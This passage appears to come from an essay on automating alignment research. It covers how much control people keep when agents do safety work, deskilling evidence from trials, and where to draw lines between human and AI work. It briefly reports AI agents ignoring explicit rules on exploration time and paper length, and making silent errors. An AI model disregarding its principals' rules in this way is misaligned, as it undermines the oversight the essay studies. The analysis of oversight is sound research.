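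People kept all formal authority over the release. Specialist teams reported on the model's capabilities, a separate team criticised their findings, and Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy made the final decision. Some of the evidence also came from outside the evaluation code. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out dangerous research ability, so the company relied mainly on people's impressions and a survey of 16 staff. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. METR had good reasons to criticise the survey, but a faulty scoring program could not have directly changed the staff's answers.

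So the case shows that a model helped with work that informs a safety decision, but not that the model changed the decision. To find out whether it did, someone would have to rebuild the affected evaluations without the model's help and compare the results.

### The case that people keep control

Delegation can also increase a person's real authority over the decisions she cares about. In the model, *E* is the chance that the boss is informed about a particular decision, and it can differ between decisions. A researcher who stops checking file formats may be much better informed about whether her question is worth asking. Setting incentives aside, Aghion and Tirole find that a boss should delegate decisions that matter little to her or on which she can trust the subordinate, and keep the important ones.

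Coding data fit this pattern. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An AI model classified the decisions, and picking from options Claude proposed may well have counted as the user's decision. Even so, people don't seem to be letting the agent choose their goals.

Managers have also always relied on work they didn't do. One of Aghion and Tirole's examples is a thesis adviser and a student. Few advisers rerun a student's code, and an adviser who insisted on it would have time for very few students. Instead, advisers ask about the surprising results, know which students are careful, and step in when a project is going wrong. A boss can also build a reputation for overruling people only on important matters. Heads of successful laboratories have long worked this way,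 and even if that counts as losing control, their research doesn't seem to have suffered much.

I think this is a strong argument against treating every unread line of code as a loss of control. But the comparison with students has limits. An adviser has usually done similar work herself and knows where it tends to go wrong, which may not be true of someone who has always delegated it. Students also make different choices. If one student defines sycophancy too narrowly, the mistake affects one thesis, while copies of the same model might use the narrow definition in every project in the laboratory.

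Whether delegation leaves more time to direct each project depends on how researchers use the hours it saves. Suppose a researcher has one project and spends 10 hours a week deciding what to test and what the results mean. If agents save her 20 hours a week on other work, she has 30 for these decisions. With two projects, each gets 15 hours. With three, each gets 10, the same as before, and with ten, each gets three.

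The company that He and colleagues studied used its gains to produce more, as its management had asked. Anthropic says that its staff now generate far more ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue, which must make it tempting to start too many. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded, because this encourages initiative in their subordinates. That benefit mostly disappears when the subordinates are AI agents, so a research group gains less from overloading its reviewers.

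### How to tell which view is right

Both views predict that people will approve more work automatically, let agents run for longer and rarely overrule them. Counting overrulings, which Aghion and Tirole suggest as one measure of real authority, therefore won't show which view is right. A low count could mean that the researcher examined the agent's choices and agreed, or that she never examined them. Aghion and Tirole also warn that subordinates stop proposing what they expect the boss to reject. AI models trained on human approval might behave similarly.

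A better test would adapt the experiment with the dangerous commands. Researchers would agree in advance that some of the agent's work will contain a planted choice they would reject if they examined it. This might be a scoring program that ignores hedged agreement, a summary that omits the main contrary result, or a shortlist without the experiment the researcher privately ranked first. The share of planted choices they notice is an estimate of *E* for that type of decision. To detect a fall from 80% to 60%, a research group would need about 80 planted choices at the start and another 80 later, when it delegates more.

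If people are losing control over the higher functions, they should notice fewer of these planted choices as delegation grows. If they are only becoming more selective, they may miss dangerous commands or coding slips more often, but should keep noticing bad definitions, missing evidence and missing options. To check separately whether easy execution is changing its agenda, a group could write down which problems it considers most important, regardless of how easily agents could work on them, and look a year later at where its time and computing power went. A large shift toward problems with a ready-made score would suggest that easy execution had changed the agenda, unless the group could point to something it had learned in the meantime that justified the shift.

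## What junior researchers lose when they stop implementing

Experienced researchers who delegate their coding remember what went wrong when they did it themselves. Junior researchers who start out with agents may never have that experience, and in ten years they may be deciding whether to believe an agent's results. Some of Anthropic's engineers raised a similar worry about their own skills in the company's 2025 survey. Trials so far suggest that people who let AI write code they don't yet understand learn less from the task. These trials mostly tested coding and schoolwork, often in a single session, so nobody has shown that such people also become worse researchers.

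### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Tacit skill is knowledge that people gain by doing something and find hard to put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we know more than we can tell. Most people, for example, can recognise a face but can't explain how they do it.

The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics when he studied seven British laboratories that were building a new kind of gas laser (*The TEA Set*, 1974). Nobody he interviewed had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or hired people from one that already had a working laser. Even visits often weren't enough, because the people who had built the lasers didn't fully know which details mattered. One researcher credited his earlier experience for his realising that another laboratory's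 laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer, which everyone then thought unimportant.

Some of this knowledge was secret rather than tacit. The laboratories competed, and one scientist admitted to giving visitors true but incomplete information. But secrecy doesn't explain why one group couldn't get its laser to run, even though it believed it had built an exact copy of a working one.

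Machine-learning researchers use a similar skill when they look at a loss curve, a graph of how wrong a model's predictions are as training goes on. They can write down some of this skill as rules. For example, if an untrained model has to choose among ten equally likely answers, its loss should start at about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), so a curve that starts at 0.5 suggests the answers have leaked into the inputs. A rule for when a curve looks a little too smooth is harder to write. People learn to recognize that by watching many runs and finding out later which ones had gone wrong.

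Debugging also teaches people which results are fragile. Suppose a junior researcher on the sycophancy project spends two days tracing an apparent improvement to a wrong prompt template that made many replies unreadable. In her next experiment she will count unreadable replies from the start, and she will ask for that count when she reviews a colleague's work. If an agent had fixed the template overnight, the result would be just as correct, but she would have learned to count unreadable replies only if she had read about the fix and understood why it mattered.

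*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) makes the same argument about statistics. A student needs to have worked through a method by hand, not just learned to run the software package, to see when AI-written code misapplies it.

People can write down more of this than one might expect. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) condensed 908 documents from open-source projects into short guides for an AI agent, including one on diagnosing silent failures in training. A junior researcher could read the same guides, but much of the advice presumably exists because somebody once ran into the problem and reported it. The agent could add guides from its own experience, but it never did.

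### Learning a library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, one of them a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half of them could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

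The AI group scored about 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI scored about 65%. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17%, but it was 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance. However, everyone in the AI group completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

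The people without AI probably learned more because they ran into more errors. The median participant in that group ran into three, compared with one in the group with AI. The group without AI also ran into many more errors caused by misunderstanding Trio itself.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
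|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

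The twelve people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged 69%, so they seem to have learned about as much as people without AI. But they chose how to use the assistant, and better or more curious programmers may have asked more questions. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, cautions that these patterns don't establish cause. People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, which suggests that thinking about the code mattered more than typing it.

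Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The trial is therefore better evidence about programmers learning a new tool than about complete beginners.

### Later trials

An agent leaves its user less to do than a chat assistant does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer-science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe with a randomly assigned tool, either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. The students then answered questions about their own code without seeing most of it, and added new features without the agent.

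The agent users built the first version faster and more accurately, but their understanding of it was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. They did slightly better at adding features because they started from better code, but they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that advantage. With the agent's help, novices handed in code as accurate as that of more knowledgeable students but understood less of it, so a mentor who saw only the code could not have told the two groups apart.

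Trials outside coding have also found that people using AI can do better work but learn less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 consultants learned data science. Those with AI did better work, but they were worse at answering technical questions about their new skills, worse at recognising the AI's limitations, and more confident in it. All three effects would make it harder for them to supervise AI later.

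AI help doesn't always do lasting harm. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game better while they had AI help but had no reliable advantage afterwards.

### From one session to a career

None of these trials measured research skill, such as noticing that an experiment measures the wrong thing. The Trio quiz tested only whether participants understood a library. They also had little reason to care about Trio after the session, whereas a junior researcher uses the same tools for years and has to deal with her own bugs. She might catch up later, or she might fall further behind if each project she delegates leaves her less prepared for the next.

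*Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers a longer period, using eleven quarters of data from a commercial maths platform after the release of ChatGPT. It compares problems that students could easily give to AI with ones they couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both study time and learning. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the evidence is weaker than a trial's, but it suggests that the effect doesn't disappear as people get used to the tools.

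Experts may lose skills too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of experienced doctors who began to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. Afterward, the share of their procedures without AI in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, and its interpretation is contested. Better-established evidence from aviation shows that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If research is similar, someone who stops implementing could keep the ability to write code but become worse at telling when a result is wrong.

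### How juniors in alignment now work

People who train newcomers to alignment research generally expect them to use AI. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells them to let AI write their code and spend the time on ideas and writing, because nobody will be impressed by how "human written" the code is. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* recommends AI coding tools alongside pair-programming software. It is a guide for new researchers such as fellows at MATS, where newcomers spend 10 to 12 weeks on alignment research with experienced mentors. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), written in a MATS extension programme, discloses that AI gave substantial help with its mathematics, so the delegation extends beyond code.

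These examples show what juniors do, but not what they learn or what their mentors have noticed. MATS reports that its 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers and that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Both figures could stay high while fellows understood less of their own code, as the novices in Balepur's study did. Some MATS applicants take coding assessments, but these only measure their skills before the fellowship. Shen worked on the Trio trial as a fellow in a similar program at Anthropic, but the trial tested hired programmers rather than fellows.

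MATS could run its own trial by randomly choosing half its fellows to implement their first experiment by hand, then later giving every fellow an agent's finished project with a hidden fault. If 60% of the fellows who had worked by hand found the fault, compared with 40% of the others, MATS would need about 200 fellows to detect the difference reliably. At its past average of about 110 fellows a year, that would take almost two years, or less if each project contained several faults.

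Some junior researchers may stop implementing because they are no longer asked to. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted in Willison (2026), used to test some new ideas by asking a student to run a short experiment. He can now test them with Claude Code and a few days of computing. This spares the student a chore, but it also removes a small, low-risk task the student could have learned from.

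Fellows still pass on some knowledge in person, as researchers did in the laboratories Collins studied. In *mats 9 retrospective and advice*, a fellow describes avoiding two dead ends because other fellows mentioned over dinner that people were already working on the ideas.

### The case for starting with agents

A junior researcher who would once have spent a fellowship on one experiment might now finish three. She would choose three questions, interpret three sets of results and hear three rounds of criticism. If judgement about problems and evidence matters most, she may develop it faster. A commentator quoted by Willison (2025) reports that juniors who use AI carefully can spend twenty minutes comparing options instead of three hours looking for them, and use the saved time to learn.

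Whether this is a good trade depends on which failures are worth learning from. Suppose a project done by hand involves 30 bugs, and an agent fixes 27 of them before the junior researcher sees them. She would need ten projects with an agent to work through as many bugs as in one by hand. But if the valuable lessons come from conceptual mistakes that agents miss, such as a sycophancy measure that doesn't account for stubbornness, she could learn about three times as much from three projects as from one.

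AI can also teach. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a preregistered trial with 54 participants in which those who learned most had a workspace for writing, running and debugging code, and an AI tutor that withheld complete solutions. All participants had some form of AI, so the trial can't show whether they learned more than they would have without AI. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) reports that in the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, adding guardrails to the AI tutor largely removed the harm to later performance. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from letting AI supply the answers.

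Earlier tools also removed skills that few people now miss. Most machine-learning researchers no longer work out by hand the derivatives needed to train a model, because software does it. Experts can be wrong about which of their skills matter. In Collins's study, one laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 trying to machine the laser's electrodes precisely. Another filed them roughly into shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of these lasers worked.

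*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that a calculator takes over one narrow procedure, while generative AI can take over the thinking that gives the procedure its meaning. The researcher Johnny Tian-Zheng Wei responds to such worries by saying that controlling code one didn't write is an old problem. He points out that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said in 2020 that he no longer coded and mostly merged other people's changes. But Torvalds had worked on Linux for almost thirty years by then, so while his example shows that an expert can supervise code he didn't write, it doesn't show that someone can become an expert without writing any.

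### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What the junior does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reimplementation by hand | Reproduces a known result without AI before delegating similar work | Days or weeks of slower work |
| Prediction | Writes down the result she expects before she sees it | A few minutes per experiment |
| Planted bugs | Looks for a fault that her mentor has hidden in the code | The mentor's time to prepare it |
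| Supervised review | Explains her code and results to a mentor | The mentor's time, every week |
| Feedback on delegation | Sees what she may fail to learn when she asks AI for the answer | Very little, once someone has built it |

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Schneider, 2026) tested feedback on delegation in a preregistered experiment. The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would hand the answer over to AI. If half of people would otherwise have handed it over, about a third would with the feedback. The feedback also raised the odds of success on a test without AI by about 50%. A reward for relying less on AI changed neither outcome.

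The Trio trial indirectly supports reimplementation by hand, since people who worked without AI learned more. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that students reproduce known results even when a model can predict them. Two weeks of this would take up a sixth of a 12-week fellowship. A ban on AI is also hard to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

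Predicting a result before seeing it gives a junior researcher quick feedback on her judgement. If she expects sycophancy to fall from 60% to about 50% and the table shows 36%, she has a reason to look for a fault before she trusts the result. If an agent starts forty runs overnight, she can't predict every result, but she can predict the main comparison. Finding planted bugs gives her practice in debugging, where the AI group in the Trio trial was furthest behind. The mentor should plant them in a separate copy of the project, so that none affects a real result. None of the trials described here tested either method.

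Supervised review takes the most time from senior researchers. Mentoring five fellows for an hour a week each takes 60 hours over a 12-week programme. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that juniors do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they can perform and judge them independently, and that institutions reward mentoring even when it means fewer publications for senior staff. AI could take over some of the reviewing. In *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026), 73% of students reported that an AI reviewer improved their understanding of good coding practices. A mentor should still ask students to explain their code, because they can overestimate how much they understand.

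## Whether a lasting line can be drawn

Which skills junior researchers should keep practising depends on which work people will still be doing in ten years. Researchers and companies have proposed several lines between the work to hand over and the work to keep. To be of use in planning, a line should pass four tests:

1. People can state it clearly enough that two researchers would sort the same task the same way.
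2. People can tell when someone has crossed it.
3. People can afford to keep it, even if a competitor doesn't.
4. It still makes sense as models improve. "People write the code because AI's code rarely runs" was a sensible rule for a while.

The table gives a rough verdict on five proposals.

| Proposal | Can people state it? | Can they see a crossing? | Can they afford it? | Does it outlast better models? |
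|---|---|---|---|---|
| People set goals and judge results | Only roughly | Seldom | Less and less, as everything else speeds up | Only if people choose it for its own sake |
| Delegate only what a test can settle | Fairly well | Yes, if they agree on the test first | Yes, but the hardest work stays with people | The rule does, but the work it covers changes |
| Keep what is costly to reverse | Yes, for single acts such as a release | Yes, for those acts | Yes, if each decision depends on limited evidence | Yes, if people accept the price |
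| Work together at every stage | Poorly | Seldom | It costs the most time | Only if people choose it for its own sake |
| No line lasts | Yes, as a moment of handover | Yes | Cheap, unless the trust is misplaced | It assumes that no other line does |

### People set the goals and judge the results

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes several futures, including one in which AI does most of the development while "humans continue to set research directions and judge results". The company thinks it is probably heading toward this one. The sycophancy project shows where the division between human and AI work becomes unclear.

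Suppose an agent writes the program that measures how often the model agrees with a mistaken user. In this invented example, the test has 1,000 questions, and the model answered 700 of them correctly before any user gave an opinion.

| Sides with the mistaken user | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| On the 700 questions it knew | 280 (40%) | 280 (40%) |
| On the 300 it didn't know | 240 (80%) | 90 (30%) |
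| On all 1,000 | 520 (52%) | 370 (37%) |

Measured sycophancy falls by 15 points if the program divides by all 1,000 questions, but doesn't change if it counts only the 700 the model knew the answers to, because the model still abandons as many correct answers as before. Choosing between them takes one line of code, but it is also a design decision, because it defines what the experiment measures, and part of evaluation, because it affects whether the training is judged to have worked. A rule that gives coding to agents and evaluation to people would therefore assign this line to both.

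Other work that looks clear-cut also requires judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent testing a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to interpret what the model did. A reader commenting on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) says that a model writing a new program makes dozens of such judgements, spread so widely that checking them all is impractical.

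People could draw the line around specific decisions instead of functions. For example, a researcher might write down the metric and lock the scoring code before the agent starts. She can then tell if the agent crosses the line, because the file will have changed. But this protects only the decisions she thought to list, and she could easily forget to specify the metric's denominator.

How much this line slows research depends on how much of the work people keep. Leike, now at Anthropic, says decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of the time he and his colleagues spend on alignment research. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives a much larger human share for software engineering in a conference keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the job.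 The rest was deciding what to build, and understanding, testing and maintaining it well enough to take responsibility for it. AI can make the whole job at most 1.5 times faster if people keep two thirds of the work, and at most 20 times faster if they keep 5%.

Even if people keep only 5% of the work, that share becomes harder to defend as the rest speeds up. Once AI does the other 95% 20 times faster, people account for about half of the total time. At 100 times faster, they account for 84%, which leaves a manager trying to reduce delays with little else to cut.

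### Delegate only what a test can settle

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists verifiability among the properties that matter when delegating a task. Formal proofs allow "trustless" delegation, while open-ended research needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight. A research group could apply this as a rule fairly easily, because people can tell before the work starts whether they have a test whose result they have agreed to accept.

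Leike thinks such tests already cover much of alignment research. Researchers can score how well a weak model supervises a strong one, and use auditing agents to score how well a production model behaves. Where no score exists, he suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimise against it, and revising it until it is hard to cheat. But he calls automated auditing "very imperfect", so it is debatable whether an audit score can establish how well a model behaves.

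*Automation collapse* (Irving, Korbak and Hilton, 2024) identifies a bigger problem. Suppose agents invent a training method against sycophancy, and people accept it because the trained models pass every test. Their confidence depends on whether the tests would have caught a bad model. Passing the tests doesn't show that they would, so people have to argue for it themselves, just as they would for a method of their own. That argument would be wrong for a test that measures only whether a model gives in to users, since a stubborn model would pass. People could also check the AI's reasoning about its method, but only if they can follow it.

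This line therefore has agents search for a method and people justify the test. People also have to renew that justification. Chen and colleagues note that people must adapt benchmarks to each model, because the tasks become too easy for more capable ones. They also didn't test whether their agents' fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, so a fix that passes a test once may not work in the finished product. Leike expects that when models act in ways people can't understand, research will feel like raising a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

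Better tools could also move work the other way, by making it possible to test some things that are now left to judgement. The rule could stay the same for years while agents gained or lost a lot of work under it.

### Keep what is costly to reverse

*Intelligent AI Delegation* also considers how serious a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it. On this view, an agent may run any experiment it can safely repeat, while people decide whether to release a model, delete the only copy of a dataset or give an agent access to outside systems. Such decisions are few, so a company can require a signature for each.

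Narayanan proposes a line for current systems, under which an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working on high-stakes tasks, and running automatically. He bases this on measurements of models released over about two years, in which accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The line could stop holding if reliability catches up.

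A decision that is easy to change can also influence one with larger consequences. Anyone can change the sycophancy program's denominator in a minute, but if a company releases a model because of the 15-point fall, the mistake reaches every user. To keep control of the release, people would have to check the evidence it depends on. If that evidence is 50 studies of 40 runs each, and each run takes ten minutes to check, one person needs about eight weeks, which a company can manage. With 500 studies, the same check takes more than a year and a half, so people would have to limit how much evidence a release depends on or check only a sample.

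*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, aims to keep delegation reversible. The team keeps a register of what it has delegated, how much autonomy the AI has, why, and how well it has done. Anyone can move a task back to a person without stigma. The stated reason is that organisations under pressure to produce tend to "ratchet delegation upward". A register would help people see when they had crossed a line, but going back may still be difficult. Leike reports that in an informal poll around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

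### Work together at every stage

Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's research lab FAIR, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that people and AI should do research together rather than divide it between them. They want developers to build AI specifically for this purpose. People and AI would work together to choose problems, create benchmarks, design and run experiments, analyse errors and develop the values that a model should follow. Weston and Foerster call this co-improvement because it is meant to make people more capable too. They argue that it would be faster than full automation, since people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, since people could steer at every step.

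Evidence is mixed on whether people still add something at every stage. Human direction greatly improved the benchmarks in *Aligning Autoresearch*, but ideas from human researchers hardly helped Anthropic's agents raise their score on a fixed measure.

The researcher Daniel Paleka argues for joint work in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* because he wants to shorten the time between a researcher's idea and its result. AI would turn instructions into code, run and monitor experiments, look for bugs and point out anomalies, and the researcher would decide what to try next. Most of the AI's tasks are coding and execution, so in practice his proposal is close to drawing the line by function.

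Paleka recommends this only "for the time being". In *Four views of AI automation* (2025), he expects models to take over a growing share of the decisions inside an AI company, until Claude takes most of Anthropic's actions. Companies could bring this about by recording what their researchers do and training models to imitate it. Close collaboration would then produce the data used to automate the researchers' part of the work.

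Weston and Foerster face a similar difficulty. They expect AI to "continue to outpace us in more and more dimensions" and eventually to become a system that can improve itself. But they also want people to remain "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of decisions. Once AI is better at a stage of research and a person's contribution no longer improves the result, that person is necessary only because a rule requires their involvement.

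A rule that a researcher must take part in each stage would be hard to enforce, because someone who glances at a stage and someone who rethinks it have both taken part. A group could record how often a person's contribution changed what happened next, but it would also have to decide how often is enough.

Narayanan is more willing to argue for a rule. He wants researchers to set clear boundaries and expects their effort to shift from building systems to evaluating them. He calls automated peer review a trap, because a field that let AI judge its papers would give up control over its direction. He also thinks science exists partly to help people understand things, which an answer nobody understands doesn't do.

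He applies this to his own work. He avoids using agents as black boxes, and he tries to master a task before using AI for it, because otherwise he loses what little skill he has. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working. He concedes that people may be unable to stay ahead this way in the distant future, but he thinks it is far too early to give up.

### No line lasts

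Anthropic suggests that research taste "might be just another AI capability". Leike's goal, which follows from this, is to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. In his 2023 interview with Filan, he said he would want 99% or 99.9% of tasks automated. If all tasks took equal time, people would do 24 minutes of each 40-hour week of research at 99% automation, or about two and a half minutes at 99.9%.

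Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* uses a similar milestone, which is safely automating alignment research at the level of top human experts. He worries that alignment may need a lot of work quickly, and human researchers are slow and few.

Leike argues that people only need an automated researcher at about their own level and don't have to align a superhuman system directly. They can understand the automated researcher's work because it is in their own field, and if people could have solved the rest of the problem, so can the automated researcher. He admits that AI may continue to lack taste, but thinks researchers could compensate by letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments.

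The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people can check an automated researcher because they understand its work. Nineteenth-century physicists understood the arguments for the aether and were still wrong about it. Repeating an experiment doesn't help if every copy of the model misjudges what the experiment measures. Leike reports little progress in 2025 on training models for hard tasks without clear criteria. He also says that current alignment work is on "easy mode" because people can read what the models produce.

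This proposal still needs one human decision, which is when to start trusting the model. People have to make it before they have a model whose judgement they trust more than their own, and it is hard to reverse. Even those who think no lasting line can be drawn therefore need to keep decisions of this kind in human hands for a while.

### Predictions that have come due, and those that haven't

The clearest forecast of which work will stay human is in Africa's *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). In March 2026 he predicted that AI would soon do nearly all well-specified technical work, such as running a set of tests from written instructions, but he expected judgements about formalisations and research directions to stay human for at least 18 months. A formalisation turns a vague worry into a precise question, for example by splitting sycophancy into a yielding rate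 and an updating rate.

| Prediction | When it falls due | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Africa: AI can do tasks that take a person between 1.25 and 4 days | October 2026 | Due, but hard to score |
| An unnamed person whom Africa quotes: people may no longer have better views than AI | End of 2026 | Little sign of it in tests of research taste; Africa himself called it highly speculative |
| Africa: AI does nearly all specified technical work for most alignment tasks | September 2026 to March 2027 | Window still open |
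| Anthropic: Claude's code is better than its engineers' | By about June 2027 | Not yet due; roughly equal in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's superalignment team: solve its problem in four years | July 2027 | Not yet due, but the team no longer exists |
| Africa: judging formalisations and directions stays human | Until September 2027 | Not yet due; consistent with the evidence so far |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |

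Africa's October figures show that a forecast's date can arrive without anyone being able to check the forecast. He started from METR's estimate of 14.5 hours and seems to have counted 24-hour days, so his middle estimate of two days is 48 hours, or about six working days. But Anthropic reports that METR estimated "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure.

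His forecast about specified work looks plausible but isn't settled. In August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research work and did none of it fully autonomously. Those figures include work that Africa would not call specified, so they can't refute him. Agents have done all the engineering for whole projects, but they make silent errors often enough that people may still need to check the work for years after AI starts running it.

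The evidence on judgement mostly supports him so far. When agents tackled the central questions of two unpublished papers, the papers' authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that both agents left more than half of their budget for AI calls unspent and ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length. Better software around the model might fix those faults without improving its judgement. Africa was one of the study's many co-authors, so the study isn't fully independent support for his forecast.

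It may still be hard to say in September 2027 whether he was right, because he knows of no good benchmark for formalisation and calls the quantitative evidence "Thin!". A practical check would be to count how many of the measures newly adopted by alignment researchers by then are ones that an AI proposed and selected without a person choosing among the options.

Africa also lists developments that could prove him wrong. Researchers might find ways to generate testable predictions quickly from a formalisation, which would let AI learn from the results. Training on one kind of reasoning might suddenly carry over to others. Or models might turn out to be able to replace taste by searching through many possibilities. People now keep this work because AI does it badly, and each of these developments would remove that reason.

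### Keeping work by necessity and by choice

People can keep a task for themselves because AI does it badly, or because they want a person to do it even if AI would do it better. As long as AI is worse at the task, both reasons lead to the same behaviour, and a group may not know which reason it is acting on.

Suppose the members of a research group choose ten projects a year, and 20% succeed. If only 10% of an AI's choices would succeed, the group gets one more successful project a year by choosing for itself. If 30% of a better model's choices would succeed, it gets one fewer. A group that kept the choice only because people were better at it would then have no reason to keep it, while a group that wanted a person to be accountable for its direction would still have its reason, but would have to decide whether it justifies losing one successful project a year.

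People might also keep a task because their mistakes differ from AI's. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 5% of serious faults, a person misses 30%, and their misses are independent. Adding the person cuts the share of serious faults missed from 5% to 1.5%, a drop of 3.5 percentage points. If a later model misses only 0.1%, adding her cuts that to 0.03%, a drop of only 0.07 points. This reason for keeping people on a task can outlast their being better at it than AI, but it also weakens as models improve.

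A lasting line between the work people delegate to AI and the work they hold back has to rest on reasons that don't depend on how well AI performs. Accountability is one such reason, and Narayanan's view that science is for human understanding is another. A third comes from the sycophancy project, where how far a model should defer to its users is partly a question about what people want from it. They may want to settle that themselves even if an AI could predict their answer.

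Most of the lines people now draw rest at least partly on necessity. Anthropic says people have the advantage in taste "for now", and Paleka recommends joint work "for the time being". A line drawn by stakes can rest on necessity or on accountability. People who keep release decisions because agents are unreliable should expect to hand them over eventually, but those who keep them because someone has to answer to the public need not. A register like the one in *HAIF* could record which reason applies and what loss the group would accept before changing its mind.

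People who keep a line by choice may later abandon it. In the example, a group whose people still choose the projects has one fewer success a year than a rival that leaves the choice to AI. If both groups keep the choice with people, neither falls behind, though both learn less than they could. Similarly, Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause AI development if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but thinks a pause by one company would accomplish much less. A line inside the research process would be harder for outsiders to verify than a pause, because a company can truthfully report that a person approved every project without showing that a person chose any of them.
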